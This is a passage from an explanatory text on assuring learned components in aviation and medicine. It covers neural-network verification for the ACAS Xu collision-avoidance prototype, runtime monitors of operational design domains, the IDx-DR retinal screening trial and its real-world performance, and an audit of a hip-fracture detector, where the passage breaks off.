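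The designers calculated scores for the five advisories in millions of situations and stored them in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a thinned-out version took up more than two gigabytes. Modern computers can hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they wanted a version under 120 megabytes that would run on older equipment. They trained a network to reproduce the scores. With ordinary training, it matched the table in only 72–74% of the situations that called for a turn. Penalising errors more heavily when those errors could change which advisory scored best raised the match to 90–94%.

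To speed up the calculation, the developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each pairing of the five possible previous advisories with nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five values as inputs and produces five scores, one per advisory, and the lowest score marks the best advisory. Each has 300 internal units, and all 45 fit into less than 3 megabytes. The networks are an early research prototype, and the certified system still uses tables.

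### Checking every input in a region

Each internal unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds them up, and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit outputs it; otherwise it outputs zero. This is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and it is linear on each side of zero. So if we know which side every unit is on, the whole network reduces to linear formulas, and standard software can quickly check whether any input breaks the property.

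A toy network with two units shows the procedure. Its one input, x, is the distance to the intruder in miles, from 0 to 4. The units are

a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, 3 − x)

and the score for "clear of conflict" is y = a + b. Suppose that a turn always scores 1.5 and that the lowest score wins. We want to prove that the network advises a turn at every distance. The verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an x between 0 and 4 for which y is 1.5 or less.

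Rough bounds don't settle the matter. Both a and b lie between 0 and 3, so as far as those bounds go, y could be anything from 0 to 6. The verifier therefore works through the combinations:

| Unit a | Unit b | Distances where this happens | Score y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1 to 3 | (x − 1) + (3 − x) = 2 |
| Positive | Zero | 3 to 4 | x − 1, so between 2 and 3 |
| Zero | Positive | 0 to 1 | 3 − x, so between 2 and 3 |
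| Zero | Zero | None: x would have to be at most 1 and at least 3 | – |

The score never falls below 2, so the property holds, even at the infinitely many distances that nobody would test. If the property had been that y never exceeds 2.5, the verifier would have refuted it with the counterexample x = 4, where y is 3.

Three hundred units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number, so a verifier has to skip nearly all of them. In the toy network, if we only care about distances from 1.5 to 2.5, x − 1 and 3 − x are always positive, and the verifier can ignore the other three rows. Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a verifier built on the simplex method for linear problems, keeps narrowing ranges in this way as it searches. It temporarily allows a mismatch between a unit's input and output, tries to repair it, and splits the unit into two cases only after five repairs. On the drone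 networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. But Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
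| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; refuted for 35 |
| The network never outputs "clear of conflict" for a close intruder straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
| The same for a close intruder straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone | 42 | Proved for all |
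| Four properties requiring one particular advisory throughout a region | 1 each | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory, the network outputs only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The 35 refutations were harmless. They arose because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, which the researchers judged acceptable when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row showed that one network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had shown the same disagreement, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing.

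Some of the proofs cover very small regions. The property about an approaching intruder applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. Advising a turn is correct, but a turn of 3 degrees per second can hardly change the outcome in that time, so the drone's safety depends on the advisories it received earlier.

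Verification has since become a field with an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered, and that the competition had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The organisers ran every tool on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final tests. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the 2017 method to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images.

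With images, though, part of the difficulty is writing the property to be proved. An engineer can express "an intruder 1,500 feet ahead" as bounds on two inputs, but no one knows how to express "a person on the landing pad" as bounds on a million pixels. A verifier can instead prove that small changes to one particular picture leave the output unchanged, but such a proof does not cover larger changes. Katz and colleagues ran a similar check on one of the drone networks, at five arbitrarily chosen inputs. At three of them, no change up to the largest size they tried altered the advisory, but at the other two they found changes that did.

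### From a proved property to a safe flight

Each property in the table concerns a single advisory. During an encounter, the drone gets a new advisory every second, and each turn it makes changes the situation on which the next advisory is based. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions over a whole encounter. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which make collisions easier to avoid.

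Bak and Tran began with every near-collision, meaning two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the situations in which the networks would have produced the advisories leading to that point. If a path reached back to a moment when the aircraft were out of range of each other, the networks had allowed the near-collision. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. They then replayed each failure without the rounding.

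The search usually found a genuine failure in under a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded version, and only under narrower conditions. One proof fixed the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. Another covered drones flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, although the system's range starts at 100. Checking that proof's 3.7 million cases took about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just below the speeds it covered, they found another failure of the original networks.

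Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were converging vertically. These averaged 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches had none. By the rule of three, each of those batches would put the failure rate below 2 in a million. That bound was correct, but the networks could still steer a drone into another aircraft. This is consistent with simulations by Julian and colleagues showing that a network made the system safer overall, because a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few that would not otherwise have happened.

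Proofs also treat the inputs as exact, but in flight they are only sensor estimates. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu therefore considers several possible states of the encounter, weights the scores for each and chooses the advisory with the lowest total. With this averaging, the system can violate a property proved for the network. Suppose two states are equally likely. In one, a left turn scores 1, a right turn 10 and "clear of conflict" 2. In the other, the scores for left and right are swapped. A turn has the lowest score in both states, so a verifier could correctly prove that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in either. But the average scores are 5.5 for each turn and 2 for "clear of conflict", so the drone flies straight on.

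Rounding also limits what these proofs guarantee. Reluplex uses rounded numbers because exact ones would make it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the calculation when the error grew too large, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct proof. The computer that runs the network also rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. A computer using standard double precision and rounding down gets 0 if it works from left to right, because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Two chips that add up a unit's inputs in different orders can therefore produce different scores from the same weights. The paper argues that existing verifiers have the wrong target because they prove facts about an exact mathematical model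 that no one runs. Bak and Tran's method avoids much of this problem by running the network on each rounded input, but its results apply only to hardware that computes the same values.

Someone also has to choose the right properties. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested the ten properties from 2017 on the certified tables, which the networks are supposed to imitate. Four of them fail for at least one of the five tables. For example, when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the tables don't always give "strong right" if the previous advisory was already a right turn. That may well be sensible for a drone that has begun to turn. In such cases either the table or the property is wrong, and a verifier cannot determine which.

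Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92–99% of situations where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it requires a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from changes to the tables, since the certified ones are much larger than the one Julian and colleagues described. Whatever the cause, most situations need no turn, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden the weakness.

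Engineers may not need a network for this job. Boniol and colleagues rewrote each 944-megabyte table as a decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are stored only once. Each diagram takes up less than 3 megabytes and reproduces every advisory exactly. Networks take up only half a megabyte per table, but this rises to at least 65 megabytes once engineers add the pieces of the original table that correct the networks' mistakes. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to handle several intruders at once.

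### Limits for a learned component

No one can replace a network that recognises people in photographs with a table, so aviation engineers rely on stated limits for such components. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, quote the definitions of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system should work, and "operational design domain" for those in which the learned component should work. The operational design domain lists parameters, their ranges and how often different values occur. It also has to record dependencies between parameters, such as a maximum permitted speed that depends on altitude.

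*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a component for use at take-off. It might have to handle speeds up to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. If engineers have too little data from below sea level, they restrict the network to altitudes at or above sea level. If they find that heavy cargo aircraft often take off faster than Mach 0.4, they have to exclude those aircraft or raise the limit.

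A missing parameter is harder to notice than a wrong number. If the domain lists only speed and altitude, an aircraft with ice on its wings counts as inside it. Kaakai and colleagues call data "novelty" when they fall inside the stated limits but would fall outside a complete set. A monitor that checks only the stated limits cannot detect such data.

Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built such a monitor and tested it in flight. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi coming in to land, and a network searched its camera pictures for people on the ground. The design domain allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, and flight within marked areas of one airfield. A separate program compared the sensor readings with these limits. Another measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy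 (a stand-in for contrast) and number of edges, and compared these values with those of the training pictures. The system marked a detection as trustworthy only if neither program found a problem. A guard that compares an altitude with two fixed numbers is simple enough for engineers to check by conventional means, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

On twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, the camera recorded 6,993 pictures, and the researchers labelled 587 of them by hand. Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. Inside the design domain, the figures were 96% and 87%. The improvement was this large partly because the researchers had deliberately flown too high, too low and with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The 87% is more useful to anyone deciding whether to use the system, because it means the network missed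 about one mannequin in eight even inside the design domain. Photographing the same spot many times from a hovering drone helps only if the network doesn't miss the same person each time.

Because of the altitude limit, the monitor also rejects every picture taken below 20 metres, so the system has no trusted detections for the last part of a landing, when someone might still walk onto the pad. This had no consequences in the experiment because the researchers had not connected the monitor to the autopilot. It only added warnings to a video that a person on the ground watched.

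For one flight the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it, so a threshold between those values would have detected the fault. If the team had left out the edge measure, the monitor would have accepted the blurred pictures.

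### Limits in human terms, inputs in numbers

People choose these parameters because they make sense to people, but Ryan and McDermid object in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a network does not work with them. A designer thinks in terms of rain, road markings and pedestrians, while the network receives arrays of numbers. They give the example of a piece of street art that an image recogniser labelled as a bus, which no limit on weather or lighting would have excluded. The conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may also differ from those that are hard for the network. They expect that refining the human description will fix a few more gaps at high cost, and may give engineers false confidence.

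The objection has less force for ACAS Xu, because its limits are stated in the same five numbers that the network takes as input, which is also why proofs are possible there. But two values that mean the same thing to a pilot can still be far apart as inputs to the network. In one failure that Bak and Tran report, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, as the intruder passed directly behind the drone and its measured direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Those are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the failure.

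Ryan and McDermid propose probing a trained network to find out where it works, then designing monitors to cover the gaps. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the result back into terms a safety engineer can use, and repeat the work whenever retraining changed the network. The proposal also involves studying how the network represents the world, which is part of what the three steps were meant to avoid.

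Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, agree that domains written by experts are often incomplete, and calculate them from recorded data instead. A new situation gets a closeness value between 0 and 1 for each recorded situation, and the value falls with distance. The method combines these values by the formula 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…, so a situation with closeness 0.5 to one record and 0.6 to another gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the result exceeds a threshold, the situation counts as inside the domain. This captures combinations that experts find hard to write down, such as a landing speed that is normal only in calm weather. Christensen and colleagues chose not to draw the boundary with a neural network because it would need a design domain of its own. Their method still depends on which parameters someone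 recorded, so if no one logged ice, the calculated domain will ignore it too.

Even a well-chosen condition is of little use if the aircraft cannot check it. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe software that automatically turns a written domain into a working monitor. They point out that a domain can specify cobblestones, but a sensor may have trouble telling them from concrete. One remedy is to define terms by measurements, for example "light rain" by drop size and rainfall rate.

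### European guidance

EASA's 2024 concept paper builds these ideas into its guidance for machine learning in aviation. Torens and colleagues review its requirements on operating limits. An applicant must define the parameters of the learned component's design domain and trace them to the conditions for the whole system. The system must be able to check during operation that its inputs stay within the stated ranges and resemble the expected distribution, and that its outputs stay within performance limits. It must also warn the user of unsafe conditions in time to act, and record enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards.

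The concept paper lists the checks on inputs and outputs under explainability, although an altimeter reading of 35 metres does not show why a network detected a person. EASA also asks for assurance of the learning process. If that and the explainability measures leave too much risk, the applicant has to add another layer of protection, such as a monitor that shuts off the learned component and hands over to a conventional system or a pilot. When Torens and colleagues wrote in 2025, a joint American and European committee was still drafting an industry standard to go with this guidance.

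The guidance leaves open whether a component that has left its design domain may switch back on when conditions return to normal. If it must stay off, one gust that tilts the camera too far could disable person detection for the rest of the flight. If it may switch back on, the aircraft could switch repeatedly between two systems when conditions are near the limits. Torens and colleagues suggest adding warning levels before the limit, so the pilot has time to prepare to take over.

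## Retinal screening: a narrow use tested in a prospective trial

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to give a diagnosis without a doctor also reading the images. Proofs like those for the drone networks are not feasible for software that reads such photographs. The manufacturer, IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), instead restricted the software to one narrow job and tested it on that job.

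Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues write in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) that more than 24,000 people in the US lose vision to it each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx wanted to put a camera in the clinics where these patients already go and have the existing staff operate it.

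The software first checks that the photographs are sharp, well exposed and show the right part of the eye. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, then look for the signs doctors use, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another learned component combines their findings into one result. This design makes the system less opaque than a single network that diagnoses directly from the picture. Abràmoff and colleagues also expect it to reduce the risk of racial bias, because the signs are the same in all groups. Still, no one can tell how each detector recognises its sign, and the clinic sees only the final result.

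### The authorised use

According to the FDA's decision summary, reposted on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, health care providers may use the software only for adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. They must take the photographs with a Topcon NW400 camera. The software is labelled for use in primary care clinics, with patients who have not noticed problems with their sight. The trial excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had received laser treatment, injections or surgery for the retina.

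Clinic staff have to enforce most of these limits themselves. The software can reject a blurred photograph, but it can't check whether another hospital has already diagnosed the patient with retinopathy.

The software can give two diagnoses, as Lee (2018) reported for the American Academy of Ophthalmology when the FDA authorised it. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, which includes macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it does not, the patient should repeat the test later. The software can also give no diagnosis because the photographs are inadequate, and the clinic must then retest or refer the patient. This result is also a warning, since a cataract or advanced retinopathy may be the cause.

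A negative result covers only this one disease. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. The FDA warns that patients still need a separate check for glaucoma, but someone who has just received a negative result may see little reason to book one.

### The trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. IDx paid for the trial, so an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and denied the company access to the software and the results until the trial ended.

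After each test, a certified photographer took a second set of pictures, in stereo, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the four ordinary pictures given to the software. The photographer also made a scan that measures the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's result. Their grades were therefore based on much more information than the software's result was.

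The researchers set the criteria for success in advance, with advice from the FDA. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and the targets were 85% and 82.5%. The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial rules out a sensitivity below 75%, but the true figure could still be slightly below the 85% target. Most of the missed cases were not urgent, and the software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

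An almost identical version had reached 97% in the laboratory. There, the experts had graded the same pictures that the software saw, so disease outside the frame was not counted as a miss. The laboratory pictures also hadn't been taken by beginners in a busy clinic.

The trial's main figures leave out 73 of the 892 patients who completed it. The experts produced no usable grade for 40 of them. If all of those grades had contradicted the software, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the pass mark. The software gave no diagnosis for the other 33, so it could assess 96.1% of the patients whom the experts had graded. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease. If their clinics did nothing further, the software effectively missed them, and it detected 173 of the 208 patients with more than mild disease, or 83%. If their clinics referred them all, as the FDA requires, the figure is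 183 of 208, or 88%.

Black patients made up 47% of the people left out, against 28% of those counted. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the two groups, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. Among the patients counted, they found no significant effect of race, sex or age on sensitivity, although with 198 cases the trial could detect only large differences between subgroups.

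The FDA accepted that the software would miss some patients, partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and a later screening could catch it. But a later screening would help only if the disease had become easier to see. Retesting the same day would help very little, because the software tends to repeat its mistakes. When researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 patients, 23 got the same diagnosis from every usable set of pictures.

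Alex John London cites this trial as an example of the prospective testing that medical AI needs, but the trial did not compare the software with standard care. In earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly found 33% to 73% of cases, measured against the same grading scale. Because those studies involved different patients, the comparison suggests but does not prove that the software does at least as well as a specialist.

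### What a positive result means

As with the cracked bottles, the chance that a positive result is correct depends on the base rate as well as on the software. Doctors call this chance the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

About 24% of the patients counted in the trial had more than mild disease. But the researchers had recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar to make sure there were enough cases. Of those 319 people, 32% had more than mild disease, compared with 19% of the other 500. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients at three base rates.

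| Base rate | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct | Missed cases | Share of negatives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 209 | 71 | 75% | 31 | 96% |
| 19% | 166 | 75 | 69% | 24 | 97% |
| 10% | 87 | 84 | 51% | 13 | 98% |

About three in four of the same software's positive results are correct at the first clinic, and about one in two at the last. Negative results become slightly more reliable as the disease gets rarer. The company AEYE Health saw the effect in trials of a similar product. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive predictive value of only 60% where 12.3% of patients had the disease.

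The table uses the same sensitivity for every clinic, which is optimistic. Patients with poorly controlled diabetes tend to have more severe retinopathy, which is easier to detect. The trial's analysis adjusted specificity for the special recruitment but not sensitivity, so a clinic whose patients have milder disease may well find a smaller share of its cases.

A false positive does little harm to most patients, because it leads to an examination by an eye specialist, which people with diabetes are supposed to have every year anyway. False positives matter more where specialists are scarce. If 10% of the people screened have the condition, about half of the resulting appointments would go to people who did not need them.

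### Results in ordinary clinics

The worst results for IDx-DR come from a German diabetes hospital. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, report that only 63% of 875 patients got a diagnosis. Staff could not photograph the retinas of 10.5%, and the software rejected the pictures of another 26%. Among patients with a diagnosis, the software rated the disease more severe than an eye specialist did in 41% of cases and less severe in 5%.

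Most of this happened outside the conditions that the FDA had authorised. The hospital never widened patients' pupils with eye drops, whereas nearly a quarter of patients in the American trial needed them. Staff could not retake a picture after the software rejected it, though 35% of patients in the trial needed at least one retry. Some patients were children, some had already had treatment for retinopathy, and for some the staff used a different camera. The European version also sorts patients into four grades, so its results can differ from a doctor's in more ways than those of a version with two diagnoses. The study is therefore good evidence of what happens when a busy hospital skips eye drops and retakes to save time, but not of how the software performs in its authorised use.

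The operator also made a large difference. A medical student's pictures failed the software's check for 47% of patients on the first day and for none on the fourth. After a break of 196 days during the pandemic, the failure rate had risen to 19%. One of the two nurses failed to get pictures of 16% of patients, while the other failed with 3%.

Other clinics had rates of inadequate pictures between those of the German hospital and the trial. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (2024) covers 1,350 patients, 209 of whom (15%) had inadequate pictures. Two specialists agreed with all 795 of the software's findings of no retinopathy. But the study left the 209 out of its accuracy figures, so a clinic has to add them back to estimate how many of its patients will get a correct answer.

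A screening system can also reject too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a different system in an Indian public clinic. Human graders considered 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade, many because of cataracts, but the software rejected only four. It detected 79% of the cases that needed referral and just 26.5% of those with macular oedema. Comparing products by the share of patients who get a result would still favour this system.

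Accuracy figures also depend on who decides the correct grade and which scale they use. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes a Dutch study in which three specialists graded the same patients on two scales. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other. In Germany, a single specialist examined each patient, so some of the cases in which the software seemed to grade the disease too severely may have been ones that the specialist missed. This probably doesn't explain most of them, because specialists who later graded the same photographs also gave milder grades than the software in 44% of cases.

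### From a result to treatment

The trial ended when the software gave its diagnosis, but a patient benefits only if they then see a specialist, get treatment and keep sight they would otherwise have lost. For those later steps, the case for screening relies on older evidence, which applies to people who turn up for treatment. That evidence includes an estimate, cited by Hunfeld and colleagues, that screening and early treatment cut the risk of blindness from retinopathy by about 56%.

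Many patients referred after retinal screening do not go to a follow-up visit. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,121 screenings at primary care clinics in Pennsylvania that each led to a recommendation to see an eye specialist or optometrist. Only 32% were followed by a visit within six months, although the records may have missed some visits elsewhere. Even for proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, the figure was 43%. Doctors had read these photographs, so AI did not cause the low follow-up.

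Suppose a programme screens 100 patients with the disease, with the software's sensitivity and Pennsylvania's attendance rate. The software flags 87 of them, and 28 see a specialist. Software that detected every case would raise that to 32. If half of the flagged patients attended, the existing software would be enough for 44 to see a specialist.

The software may also help with attendance, because it gives a result while the patient is still in the clinic. In Pennsylvania, patients contacted by the next day were much less likely to miss their follow-up. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, described in the same 2025 review, 51.5% of patients attended after an immediate AI result, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a human grader. In an American programme that combined IDx-DR with human graders, 99 of 279 patients attended within three months, compared with 14 of 117 in a comparison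 group, according to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025). The American patients were not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People who attend a specialist appointment after screening may still not get treatment. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* (2025) followed a programme that used AI alongside traditional screening and referred 79 people to a specialist. The researchers could find out what happened to only 25 of them. Seven of the 25 had retinopathy, and three of those seven got injections or laser treatment.

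To learn whether the software saves sight, researchers would have to assign clinics at random to use it or not, then compare their patients' vision years later. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most studies of AI in this field measure diagnostic accuracy instead. An American trial planned for community health centres goes beyond accuracy by counting how many patients get screened, referred and diagnosed. But its protocol, *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (2025), sets a follow-up period of only 180 days, which is too short to show an effect on blindness.

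### Changing the software after authorisation

The trial's results apply only to the locked version it tested. In 2018 the FDA had IDx write a protocol stating how large a change would require a new application. The agency now also lets manufacturers get advance approval for a range of later changes through a predetermined change control plan.

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of the changes' effects. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of the original application, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying each time. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

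For example, a maker of retinal software could plan to retrain it on photographs from more clinics and commit to releasing the new version only if it finds at least 87% of cases in a fresh set of graded photographs. Such a plan depends on a good test. If the company used the same photographs to test every update, it would gradually fit the software to them, and the score would rise without any benefit to patients.

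Widening the permitted use requires more evidence than retraining the system does. When Digital Diagnostics wanted to pair its system with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye and captures less of the retina, it ran a new prospective study at eight primary care practices. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes that study. The company registered the study's endpoints in advance, as it had for the original trial.

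### Reports of harm

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to, and about malfunctions that could cause them. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched the agency's database for reports on AI devices between 2010 and 2023 and found 943. Of these, 594 concerned just two types of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Two reports recorded a death, but the accompanying text in both indicated no link to the device.

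None of the reports concerned retinal screening software. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because the analysis left out devices authorised by the route that IDx-DR first took. A missed case of retinopathy is also unlikely to produce a report. If the patient's sight fails two years later, nobody may connect it with the test. Even a doctor who did might not call it a malfunction, because everyone expects the software to miss about 13 cases in 100. If it began to miss 26, no single missed case would reveal the change. Babic and colleagues point out that faults of this kind show up only when someone compares results with the truth across many patients. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so no one can turn the number of reports into a rate.

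They suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes to their training data and to the conditions of use. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has commissioned a system to monitor AI devices in use, and puts the number of authorised devices at over 1,600.

Google's retinal software in India has already been checked more directly. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), experts regraded photographs from a sample of 4,537 patients at 45 sites where the software was in use. The software had rejected 21% of the photographs, while the experts could not grade 13%. Of the photographs each could grade, the software found severe or proliferative retinopathy in 7.2% and the experts in 3.7%. The patients whom the software wrongly placed in those groups would have had no injury to report.

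## A hip-fracture detector: finding the failures behind a high score

A system with an excellent overall score can still fail badly on a group of patients too small for a trial like IDx-DR's to examine separately. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested a fracture detector that did better than radiologists, then searched for its worst mistakes.

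The detector looks for hip fractures, which are breaks at the upper end of the thigh bone. In up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture, the first X-ray is inconclusive and doctors order more scans. Late diagnosis can mean a longer hospital stay and a higher risk of death, so a program that could confirm or rule out more fractures from the first X-ray would be useful.

### A better score than the radiologists

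The researchers trained a network on 45,786 X-ray images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of which showed fractures. They kept another 4,577 images, including 640 with fractures, for testing. They took the correct answers from X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records. Surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures. The system handles only frontal X-rays of hips without metal implants.

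To compare the network with doctors, the team drew 200 fractures and 200 unbroken hips from the test images and showed them to five radiologists. The network's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At the chosen threshold of 0.62, the network caught 191 of the 200 fractures (95.5% sensitivity) and raised one false alarm (99.5% specificity). Both percentages were higher than those of any doctor in the study.

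The scoring was somewhat hard on the doctors. They could answer that a hip was definitely broken, probably broken, probably not broken or not broken, and only "definitely" counted as finding a fracture. The researchers chose this rule to learn how many extra scans the network could save. When they also counted "probably broken", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, and its confidence interval included the network's score. The radiologists also knew nothing about the patients except that they had come to an emergency department.

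### The same ranking, a different threshold

The team then ran the unchanged network on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them showing fractures. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly lower than in Adelaide. But at the threshold of 0.62, the network missed 10 of the 40 fractures, so its sensitivity fell to 75%. With so few fractures, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%, but even 87% is well below the Adelaide result. The researchers judged the system unusable at Stanford with that threshold.

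The AUC did not reveal the problem because it measures only ranking. Suppose three fractures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at one hospital and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 at another, and every unbroken hip scores below 0.1 at both. The AUC is a perfect 1 at each hospital, yet a threshold of 0.62 catches every fracture at the first and none at the second.

The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to get the sensitivity at Stanford back above 95%. Sensitivity was then 97.4% and specificity 87.8%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the new threshold after seeing the Stanford results. A hospital adopting the system would need one set of its own X-rays to choose a threshold and a second set to test it.

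Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), includes an earlier version of the study. In it, Oakden-Rayner admits that the team had no reasonable explanation for the shift. Differences in hospital routine may have caused it. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues had found in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019) that another network relied on facts about the patients and their care, which vary between hospitals. Nobody has shown that this happened at Stanford. The hospital could still have discovered and corrected the fall in sensitivity without knowing the cause.

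### What the average hid

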